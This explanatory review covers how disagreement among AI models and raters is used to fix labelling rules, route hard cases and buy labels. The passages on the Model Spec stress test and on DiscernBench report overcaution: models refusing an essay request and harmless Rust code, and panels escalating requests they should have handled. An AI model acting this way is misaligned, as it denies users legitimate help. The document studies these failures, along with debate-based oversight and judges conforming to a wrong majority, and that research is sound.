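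Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such passages by generating more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values. They drew the values from a list of 3,307 that an earlier study found in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The model has to choose between following the instruction and protecting the business from a bad decision.

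Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The disagreement score is the larger of the two values' standard deviations across the twelve answers. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high. For example, six answers scoring 3 and six scoring 6 have a standard deviation of exactly 1.5.

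They then checked whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed specification publicly available at the time. Three AI judges read the whole document and voted on each answer. An answer failed if the majority found that it broke the rules or that its compliance was unclear. Each row of the table covers 1,000 requests.

| Requests | At least one model failed | All five models failed |
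|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The middle column is unsurprising, since models that answer very differently are more likely to include one that breaks a rule. The last column is more informative about the Model Spec, because if five very different answers all fail, there may be no answer that satisfies every rule. Someone would have to read about 90 random requests to find a request where all five answers fail, but only about 20 of the requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed. Disagreement among models that share a specification was also a better guide to these requests than disagreement among all twelve models, some of which differ because their developers want different things.

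Reading the disputed requests turned up several kinds of fault:

- Two rules can conflict. The Model Spec tells models to assume that users mean well, but also to withhold dangerous information. If a request could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm, helping may break one rule and refusing may break the other.
- A rule can be vague. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another stressed market forces. The judges found that both had failed to take an objective point of view, and it is hard to say what an objective answer would be.
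- A rule can be too coarse. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items for self-defence. Some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves and others just refused, yet every answer passed.

Other disputes had nothing to do with the specification's wording. Some larger models refused to write code using "unsafe" types, an ordinary feature of the programming language Rust, while smaller ones correctly treated the request as harmless. Rewriting the specification wouldn't be the obvious way to fix that.

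The exact percentages are not very reliable because they depend on the judges' votes, and the judges' agreement was limited (kappa = 0.42). Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% of answers, while the other two judges objected to about 36%. One of those two, o3, was also among the five models being tested. The results also depend heavily on the voting rule. All five models failed on 9.7% of the most disputed requests by majority vote, but on 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer.

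Zhang and colleagues treat disagreements between the AI judges as further evidence that the rules are unclear. They checked these disagreements and attributed most of them to differing interpretations rather than oversights. In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. The judge o3 approved the response because nothing in the curriculum was false. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out well-established science sacrifices accuracy. Adding a sentence about omissions to the Model Spec could settle this.

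A search for disagreement alone would have missed at least one problem. Every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers argue that this breaks the rule that no topic is off limits, and they point to a similar example in the Model Spec in which the model should help a tobacco company with a business plan. A defender of the refusal could cite the rules on factual accuracy, so OpenAI needed to decide which rule takes priority.

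The study recommends clearer definitions and more examples, but it didn't revise the Model Spec to measure whether the conflicts went away.

### Asking the public

Models can show that a rule is unclear, but someone still has to decide what the rule should require. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to involve the public in those decisions. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their rankings.

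People ranked the answers without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the document and compared the two sets of rankings. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

A gap could mean that people disliked a rule, or that GPT-5 Thinking had misread it. OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might have ranked the answers differently, and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced GPT-5 Thinking. That training could have inflated the 80% if the model sometimes ranked answers by what people tend to like instead of what the document requires.

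The team tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes to the guidelines. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording and kept the suggestions that brought GPT-5 Thinking's rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported those changes. The researcher noticed points that the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read all the responses from a much larger group.

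OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces some of the results. One adopted change concerned persuasive political writing. The old rule allowed "general" political content that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new rule defines "general" as written for a broad or unspecified audience, and applies the permission to content about any politician, party or campaign.

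Many participants supported a request for political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI turned it down because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. OpenAI postponed another popular proposal, to allow erotica for consenting adults, until it had done more research and built safeguards.

The change to political content clarified an existing rule, while OpenAI did not adopt the two popular proposals that would have loosened restrictions. There is a reasonable case for this, since participants considered one prompt at a time and could not see, from ranking four replies to a single user, what a million targeted messages would do to an election. But it also means that the public mainly helped OpenAI identify which rules to review. The company made the decisions and didn't ask participants whether the final wording reflected what they had meant.

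The exercise also focused on views that participants shared. OpenAI left disagreements among participants for future research, so the hardest cases, where any rule would displease a large minority, stayed unresolved.

### Too many rules, and whose they are

The same participants also wrote their own criteria for good answers. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published around 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts, an average of 15.4 per prompt, and some contradict each other. If a developer turned them all into rules, an answer that followed every rule for its prompt would often be far too long, if it were possible at all.

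If guidelines gain a rule for every dispute, their rules will come into conflict too. Ten rules form 45 pairs that could conflict, and twenty form 190. Most of the conflicts in the stress test were between principles that are sensible on their own. A rule added for one case can also create problems in others, as some of the new guidelines did in Chen and Zhang's experiment.

General rules may need fewer case-by-case fixes. In the tutoring project, GPT-5.6 Sol revised the codebook better when given the experts' answers with a summary of the recurring confusions (58.0%) than with the individual disputed utterances (55.2%). Rationale labelling did even better with individual cases, but there the model had the experts' verdict on each one.

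Shortening the rules can also mean overriding some people's requests. Hitzig and colleagues made a shorter version of their collection, with up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants had made conflicting requests. One wanted the answer to keep to economics and avoid moral or religious commentary. Another wanted it to explain the Islamic context, and others wanted it to discuss the effects on women. The short version leaves out the religious context and requires a mention of gender equality, which goes against the request to keep to economics.

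This pruning did not worsen results on the researchers' main measure. In a follow-up study, the short list matched the crowd's combined ranking of new answers on 76% of comparisons, and the full list on 75%. But a combined ranking is an average, so it would barely show a loss that fell on a minority. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives".

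A new rule can hide a minority view more thoroughly than a majority vote does. After a vote, the outvoted labels still exist, and a later team can find them. Once raters have to follow a rule, those who disagree with it stop recording their own view. The disagreement that exposed the problem then disappears from the next batch, whether the rule resolved a confusion or imposed one group's opinion. The tutoring codebook carries a mild form of this risk, because the models apply two people's idea of a good hint to every transcript they label.

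Written rules have the advantage that people can read them, object to them and change them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the specification as an evolving document, with a process for modifying individual parts. That process needs evidence that a rule is wrong, but raters who follow the rule won't provide it. A developer can get some of this evidence by keeping the labels and raters' reasons from before each rule change, and by occasionally giving contested examples to new raters who haven't seen the rule.

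## Panels of AI judges that debate or pass cases upward

In the tutoring project, disagreements among six models helped experts repair the rules. Developers more often use disagreements to decide which examples need a closer look. In a cascade, cheap models label every example, and their label stands unless they disagree, in which case the example goes to a debate, a stronger panel or a person.

*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) uses a cascade to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. Two models from different companies read each page. If they transcribe a field, such as a doctor's address, identically, the software accepts it. If they differ, a person decides. A second pair of models and a second person repeat the work, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results. Agreement between models settled over 85% of 13,595 fields. On the one page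 that Yi checked against a manual transcription, the word error rate of the final text was 0.3%.

The savings come from trusting models when they agree, which is safe only if they rarely make the same mistake. Yi assumes their errors are independent, so if one model is wrong on 8.7% of fields and the other on 4.4%, both are wrong on 0.087 × 0.044 ≈ 0.4% of them.

### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

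Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that doesn't assume independence:

both wrong = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. A correlation of 0.3 would raise Yi's 0.4% to 2.1%. If both models misread an address, they may misread it differently, which would expose the error. On a yes-or-no label, two models that are both wrong always agree, because there is only one wrong answer.

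The formula also shows how many mistakes a disagreement trigger can find. Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no labels and the other on 5%:

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Share of the better model's mistakes that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 3.1% | 38% |

In practice, the correlations are well above zero, even between models from different companies. Kohli measured them for the panel of nine that was worth about two independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports them for 21 judge set-ups that checked product labels for online shops. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims.

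| Source | Same company or model family | Different ones |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The last row comes from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer.

Mixing models from different companies helps only a little. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel were all models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each company reduced the panel from 2.18 to 1.93 effective votes, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard examples.

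*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. On multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company made each model. If that trend continues, panels of more accurate models will make fewer errors overall, but a system that passes cases upward only when models disagree will miss a larger share of those errors.

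A less correlated partner can also be less accurate, which cancels the benefit. With one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found that both members of a same-family pair accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a builder would do better to test pairs on labelled examples than to choose them by company.

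Evidence is mixed on whether a panel beats its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. By contrast, the 21 set-ups in *SynthAVE* together outperformed every individual judge, even though they were worth only about 2.6 effective votes. A panel may be the safer choice when nobody has the labelled examples needed to identify the best model.

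The choice of judges can also change the verdict when a panel compares AI-written answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four model families it tested favoured answers from their own family.

Builders can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. This check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers. It misses errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

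### A safety pipeline with one round of debate

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety*, built a longer cascade at Google. They wanted difficult example images that would help a classifier apply a written safety policy. Their main version works as follows:

1. A model invents a borderline scene, and an image generator draws it. One image shows puppies for sale in the compartments of a vending machine.
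2. The classifier labels the image. So do three raters, which are separate calls to one model, Gemini 3 Flash.
3. If the raters agree with one another but not with the classifier, the image gets the raters' label. If the raters are split, each reads the arguments for both labels and votes again.
4. If they are still split, a jury of three stronger raters, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, decides by majority vote.

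In a run of 392 images, the raters and the classifier all agreed on 347. The raters unanimously contradicted the classifier on seven and were split on 38. Debate produced agreement on 27 of those 38, so the stronger model had to judge only the remaining 11, or 2.8% of all the images. The jury was unanimous on nine of them.

For each new image, the team put the four most similar examples from the collection, with their labels, in the classifier's prompt. It didn't train a model on the results. The classifier in the main test was also Gemini 3 Flash.

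| Contents of the prompt | Unsafe images missed |
|---|---|
| No policy or examples | 87.5% |
| Policy | 41.3% |
| Policy and four of 350 ordinary examples | 29.7% |
| Policy and four of 50 disputed examples | 24.5% |

Most of the improvement came from showing the model the policy. The disputed examples helped more than the ordinary ones, although the two uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. When older Gemini models ran the pipeline, the disputed examples made almost no difference, and 40.5% of unsafe images were missed. The benefit was also small on real advertisements, where Google had already refined the policy many times.

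The test set contained 918 images that an older model had misjudged without the policy, and only 46 of them were safe. A classifier that flagged every image would have had 95% precision, so the reported 97% is only a small improvement. It implies that the classifier wrongly flagged about 20 of the 46 safe images when it used the disputed examples, and about 17 when it used the policy alone.

These comparisons test which examples to show the classifier, not how to settle the labels, so none of them isolates the effect of the debate. A direct test would label the same disputed images in three ways: by the raters' first majority vote, by debate, and by sending them straight to the jury. The team also didn't check the disputed images' labels against people's, so the 27 agreements could include cases where a rater abandoned the right answer.

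Two trained experts disagreed on 24 of 100 images from the disagreement-guided process and 17 of 100 from an ordinary one. That difference could easily be chance, so it isn't clear that the disputed images were harder for people.

### A threshold with a guarantee

A cascade can also escalate when a single model is unsure. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to set the confidence threshold so that the accepted labels match people's at a chosen rate. Their AI judges decide which of two texts is better. A cheap model goes first, and if it isn't confident enough, a stronger one tries. If the strongest model is also unsure, the system gives no label, and a person can take over.

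Models are poor at estimating their own confidence. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers, its stated confidence differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by 21.5 percentage points on average. *Trust or Escalate* replaces it with "simulated annotators". The software shows the judge a few choices made by one real person, asks for its verdict, and repeats this with examples from other people. Confidence is the average probability of the winning answer:

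confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) ÷ N

If five simulated annotators give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the judge averages them and picks A with a confidence of 0.7. This method reduced the average gap to 9.5 points. Showing the judge random choices instead of real ones still reduced the gap to 11.3 points, so most of the improvement came from averaging several prompts rather than from imitating particular people.

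The next step is to choose how much confidence to require, using a small set of cases that people have already labelled. Suppose the builder will accept 10% disagreement with people. The software starts with a very strict threshold and gradually lowers it. At each step, it counts disagreements among the cases that pass and calculates a cautious upper limit for the true rate:

| Confidence required | Cases that pass | Disagreements | Upper limit |
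|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 10 (5%) | 7.6% |
| 0.8 | 300 | 24 (8%) | 10.4% |

This invented example allows a 10% chance that the limit is too low. On that basis, the software accepts 0.9. It rejects 0.8, even though the observed rate is only 8%, because the true rate could plausibly exceed 10%.

The resulting guarantee is

P(judge agrees with people, given that it answers) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the accepted rate of disagreement. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance that an unlucky set of labelled cases led to a bad threshold. It also requires new cases to come from the same source as the labelled ones. If users start asking about different subjects, the builder needs new human labels.

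A stricter target means that the judges answer fewer cases. These are the results for comparisons of summaries:

| Target agreement | Actual agreement | Cases answered |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.2% | 96.0% |
| 80% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 55.7% |
| 95% | 95.6% | 28.9% |

The system met the 90% target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials with different random splits of the data. GPT-4 never met the target when it had to answer every case.

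The savings also depend on the target. With a 90% target, the two cheaper models settled only about 31% of the summaries. GPT-4 had to judge the other 69%, and 44% of all the summaries still had no label afterwards. Simulating annotators also takes several prompts per case, so this setup could cost more than asking GPT-4 once about each summary. With an 80% target on a set of chatbot conversations, the system answered 79.1% of cases, and the cheaper models handled 88.1% of those, so GPT-4 had to judge only about 30% of the total.

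The guarantee applies to average agreement over all the cases that the judges answer, so agreement on contested examples can be much lower. Suppose 80% of those cases are easy, with 97% agreement, and the rest are contested, with 62% agreement. The overall rate is still 90%. Agreement is also measured against the human majority's label, so when five people split three to two, a judge counted as agreeing with them still disagrees with two.

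### Deciding when more reasoning is worth the cost

Sending a case to a more expensive model is wasteful if that model will fail too. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *The Differential Reasoning Router* at Wayfair, an online furniture shop which checks whether photos are suitable as a product's main image. Each photo must meet 11 rules, such as containing no added text and making the product the main focus.

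One version of the AI model answers directly, and the other spends extra computation on reasoning first. A small, separate model, the router, looks at the photo and product description and estimates three things: the chance p_d that the direct answer is right, the chance p_r that the reasoned answer is right, and the chance that both are wrong. If the last of these is high, or both p_d and p_r are low, the photo goes to a person. Otherwise the router pays for reasoning only if

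p_r − p_d > λ × extra cost

The number λ rises during training if the router spends more than its budget and falls if it spends less.

| Method | Accuracy | Sent to people | Reasoning tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 68.0% | None | 100% |
| Always reason | 69.3% | None | 0% |
| Route by the models' stated confidence | 82.0% | 20.0% | 55.2% |
| Route by estimated benefit | 82.8% | 21.7% | 66.2% |

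The accuracy figures count every decision by a person as correct. On the photos that the new router left to AI, accuracy was about 78%. If the router had sent a random 21.7% of photos to people and used AI reasoning on the rest, overall accuracy would have been about 76%, so choosing which photos to send added roughly seven points. The router's accuracy lead over confidence-based routing is within the margin of error. It more clearly reduces the amount of AI reasoning used, though that saving doesn't account for reviewers' time.

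More reasoning would have been a poor way to handle the photos sent to people, since the reasoning version was right on 33.8% of them and the direct version on 39.7%. The two versions never both failed on any of the six objective rules, such as the ban on visible people, but they both failed on 17.4% of photos for the rule that the product must be the main focus. Reviewers may also disagree about that rule, so the assumption that they are always correct is least safe in these cases.

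### Debates in front of a weaker judge

A case cannot go to a stronger judge if the strongest available models disagree on it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person or weaker model decides between them. They hoped that judging an argument would be easier than finding the answer. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer.

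*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the earlier results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. The advantage shrank when the judge could read it too, which suggests that debaters helped partly by supplying missing evidence. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran experiments in which judges had all the information, and found weak effects or none. Labelling is usually closer to these experiments, since the reviewer can see the disputed comment or image.

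Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The table shows how much the judge's score (an average F1 for correct and incorrect solutions) differed from its score under consultancy.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in points |
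|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes were not statistically significant. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a builder can check both conditions before paying for debates.

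Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique did about as well as a full debate and cost less. This may not hold for questions such as whether a joke is hateful, where a judge can't run a program to test the critic's objection.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates on little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half of the human judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate percentages fit a group of 92 people, which would mean that 53 ended with the right answer out of two. Debate clearly helped them, but a group that size could also reach 57.6%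 by guessing at random.

People were right more often when they were confident after the debate. Human judges who saw a debate alone or before a group discussion were right 61% of the time. They had at least 85% confidence in 28% of their judgements, and 75% of those were right. A cascade could accept these confident judgements and pass the other cases upward.

AI judges had mixed results. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. A small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

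Weak judges may do better with a cooperative format than with debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judge did 6.3% better than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

### When discussion makes a panel worse

Models can also discuss a label without a separate judge. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus discuss disputed labels in finance, medicine and law. Discussion improved accuracy on most of the six datasets but reduced it on one about medical notes. The best single model still outperformed the group. Gemini often changed correct labels to match the others'.

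Carro and colleagues studied this tendency to conform with newer models. They told some AI judges to hold a true belief and others a false one, showed them a debate, and then had them discuss it. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels where most members started with the true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

Outvoted judges were the most likely to switch, even when they were right. When the three copies conferred without having to agree, outvoted judges who had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those who had the wrong answer adopted the right one only 17.7% of the time. In mixed panels the pattern reversed, with outvoted judges giving up the right answer 18.7% of the time and adopting it 25.8% of the time. Conferring improved seven judges from several models from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas seven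 copies of one model slipped from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance.

This is a reason to doubt the results of the 27 debates in the image pipeline that ended in agreement, since its three raters were also copies of one model. Using different models as raters, or sending cases where they disagree directly to the jury, would reduce the risk that a correct minority switches to the majority's answer.

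Panels can also escalate cases they should settle. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) measured this with 600 scenarios based on real reports from fields such as aviation and emergency management. In each scenario, a model receives a request and must cooperate, refuse or escalate to a higher authority. Each of these responses is correct in a third of the scenarios. The researchers worded each request in four ways, some of which added pressure, and tested eight models in three set-ups.

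| Who decides | Correct decisions | Needless escalations |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 59.1% | 3.8% |
| One model, advised by one specialist | 59.9% | 15.8% |
| One model, advised by three specialists | 55.5% | 28.3% |

The last column is the share of cases that the system escalated when it should have cooperated or refused. In the third set-up, one specialist looked for broken rules, another looked for hidden harm, and the third checked whether the case needed oversight. If they disagreed, each read the others' judgments and could revise its own before the final model decided.

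The starting figure is low partly because some models hardly ever escalated, even when they should have. Three of the eight models had needless escalation rates of 0.1% or less when deciding alone, and they made the right decision only 41–51% of the time. The increase also varied greatly between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from 7.2% to 56.1%, while the smallest model's stayed at zero.

The design encourages caution because every specialist looks for a reason not to cooperate, so a labelling panel with more balanced roles might escalate less. The benchmark also tests how models handle requests rather than how they label data, and the researchers ran each set-up only once.

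Conferring doesn't seem to be the main cause of the needless escalations. When the researchers removed the second round from three of the models' panels, they rose slightly in two and fell slightly in the third. Removing the oversight specialist reduced needless escalations in all three, with the largest drop from 41.9% to 22.7%. The final model often gave a single warning too much weight. When only one specialist advised escalating, Mistral Small followed that advice 69.8% of the time, compared with 0.2% when only one advised cooperating. For most models, a majority vote among the specialists led to fewer needless escalations than having the final model weigh their advice.

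## Where a labelling budget is best spent

Escalating an example needlessly uses money that could have bought another vote on it or a label for a new example. Researchers in active learning, a branch of machine learning, study which labels are worth buying. They usually assume that unlabelled examples are free and labels are expensive, so their programs search the unlabelled examples and request labels only for those likely to improve the model.

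### Looking for examples that split a committee

In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) proposed choosing which examples to label by disagreement between models. Their method trains an even number of models on the same labelled data, then looks for an example that half of them classify as positive and half as negative. It buys a label for that example, retrains the models and repeats. Every model fits all the labels bought so far, so an even split means that those labels don't settle the answer. Either label will rule out roughly half of the remaining possibilities.

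Choosing which points to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. For example, a hidden number lies between 0 and 1, and each label reveals whether it is above or below a chosen point. Choosing the midpoint halves the interval every time, so ten labels narrow it to a width of 1/1,024. If the points are chosen at random, the expected width after P labels is 2 ÷ (P + 2), so reaching the same precision takes about 2,000 labels.

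Nobody can calculate a midpoint for most models, so the committee serves as a substitute. In the guessing game and in a simple neural network, the error fell exponentially with the number of labels, P, when the committee chose the examples, but only in proportion to 1/P when the examples were random. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) showed that two models can be enough, provided that each label yields some minimum amount of information.

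The method needs fewer labels but more searching. As the models improve, their predictions match on nearly every example, so the time to find the next contested one grows in inverse proportion to the error. That matters little if the committee takes little compute to run, but a committee of large language models may take a lot.

### The disagreement coefficient

Disagreement-based learning applies the same idea to every classifier that could still be the best one, not just a small committee. If all of them agree on an example, the program infers its label for free. If any disagree, it buys the label. The saving therefore depends on how quickly the contested region shrinks. Hanneke (2007), in *A Bound on the Label Complexity of Agnostic Active Learning*, analysed this with a number called the disagreement coefficient:

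θ = the largest value of D(r) ÷ r

D(r) is defined over the classifiers that differ from the best one on less than a share r of examples. It is the share of examples on which at least one of those classifiers differs from the best one. The calculation covers every r above a minimum set by the accuracy the builder wants.

In the guessing game, the classifiers within r of the best one put the dividing point up to r too high or too low. They disagree on a stretch of width 2r, so θ = 2 and the savings are large. Rare categories are much harder. Suppose that only 1% of examples are positive and that they all lie in one short stretch of the line. A classifier that picks the wrong short stretch is wrong on only about 2% of examples, but that stretch could be anywhere, so the disagreements among such classifiers cover the whole line and θ is at least about 50.

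In *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007) ran simulations in which the positive examples formed an interval. Their program began by requesting every label, and this phase lasted longer for shorter intervals. A moderation team looking for a rare kind of abuse would have the same difficulty, since disagreement is a poor guide until the team has found some examples.

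### What wrong labels do to the savings

The guessing game assumes that every label is right, but raters make mistakes. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 scans sorted by severity and wants to find the point from which patients need a referral. Repeatedly halving the range finds that point with ten labels if all ten are correct. If raters are right 80% of the time, the chance of that is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A single mistake can make the search miss the point, because the program discards the half that contains it and never requests another label there.

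Majority voting can fix this, but it takes many more labels. For a 95% chance that all ten answers are right, each question needs 15 votes, so the total rises from ten labels to 150. The last few questions are about scans close to the dividing point, where raters are likely to do worse. If they are right only 60% of the time there, each of these questions needs about 160 votes. Stopping early when the first votes agree would save some votes.

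Dasgupta and colleagues derived how noise affects the number of labels in general. Leaving out constants and minor terms, their method needs

θ × d × (log²(1/ε) + (ν/ε)²)

labels. Here d measures how complex the classifiers are, ν is the error rate of the best one, and ε is how much extra error the builder will accept. Without noise, ν is 0 and the total grows slowly as ε shrinks. With noise, the second term soon dominates. A learner that labels everything then needs about d × ν/ε², so active learning needs roughly θ × ν times as many labels. With θ = 2 and ν = 10%, that is a fifth. A fivefold saving is still useful, but it no longer grows as the builder demands more accuracy.

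In the simulations, mistakes concentrated near the dividing line reduced the savings more than mistakes scattered at random. Human raters' mistakes are probably concentrated near the line, since borderline examples are the ones they find hard.

### Disagreement that more data can't remove

Models in a committee make different predictions because they have been trained on too little data, so labelling the examples where they differ helps to make their predictions more similar. But people may disagree about a joke because they have different values, and buying 10,000 more opinions would measure their disagreement precisely without reducing it.

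A method called BALD tries to separate the two. It measures the uncertainty of the models' average prediction and subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual models:

disagreement between models = H(average p) − average of H(p)

H is entropy, which for a yes-or-no label is 1 bit at 50% and 0 at certainty. Two models might estimate the chance that a rater will call a comment toxic as follows:

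| Model 1 | Model 2 | Total uncertainty | Disagreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 99% | 1% | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |

In the top row, both models predict that raters will split evenly, so another label would add almost nothing. In the bottom row, the models make confident but opposite predictions, so one of them must be badly wrong and a label is worth buying. A method that measured only total uncertainty would treat the two comments alike.

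A panel of language models labelling the same examples is not a committee in this sense, because the models don't learn from the expert's answer unless someone retrains them or changes their instructions. They may therefore keep disagreeing about similar examples indefinitely.

### Active learners that chose unlearnable questions

*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti et al., 2021) tested a range of active learning methods, including BALD, on questions about pictures, with five models and four datasets, the largest containing 943,000 questions. The methods almost never did better than choosing questions at random, and some did worse.

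To find out why, the team trained a model on the whole dataset and tracked its confidence in the correct answer to each question. For 25–30% of the questions, confidence stayed low throughout training. The team read 100 of these hard questions from each of two datasets, and all belonged to a few recognisable groups. Some required reading text in the picture ("What is the first word on the black car?"). Others required outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning, and some had more than one right answer, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things.

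The active learners selected these questions first because the models' predictions on them were uncertain, and the predictions stayed uncertain after training on the answers. Random selection chose these questions only in proportion to their number, so it spent more of the budget on questions the models could learn. When the team removed half of the pool, mostly unlearnable questions, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random selection. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less.

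This helped diagnose the problem, but a project could not copy it as a method, because the team needed everyone's answers to work out which questions to remove. Many of the questions would also be learnable now. The models that Yi used to transcribe nineteenth-century directories can certainly read a word on a car. But even a better model can't determine which object on the shelf the questioner meant. Buying more labels for that question wastes money, and someone has to rewrite it or accept several answers.

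### Another vote or another example?

Most active learning research assumes that each label is final. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, compared buying new examples with buying more votes on old ones. If an unlabelled example costs C_U and a label costs C_L, then

new example = C_U + C_L, another vote = C_L

With 2N + 1 raters who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

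q = Σ C(2N + 1, i) × p^(2N + 1 − i) × (1 − p)^i, for i from 0 to N

where i is the number of wrong votes and C(2N + 1, i) counts the ways they could occur. Suppose p = 0.6 and an unlabelled example costs three times as much as a label. For 8,000 units of money, a builder can have 2,000 examples with one label each, 60% of them right, or 1,000 examples with five labels each, where the majority is right 68% of the time.

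The team simulated that choice on 12 datasets by randomly flipping correct labels. The smaller, cleaner collection produced better models on 11 of them and tied on the other. Even when unlabelled examples were free, collecting more votes on existing examples could help more than labelling new ones if raters were poor and the model already had enough examples. In one test with 100 examples and raters who were right 60% of the time, extra votes helped more. New examples helped more when there were 50 examples and raters were right 80% of the time.

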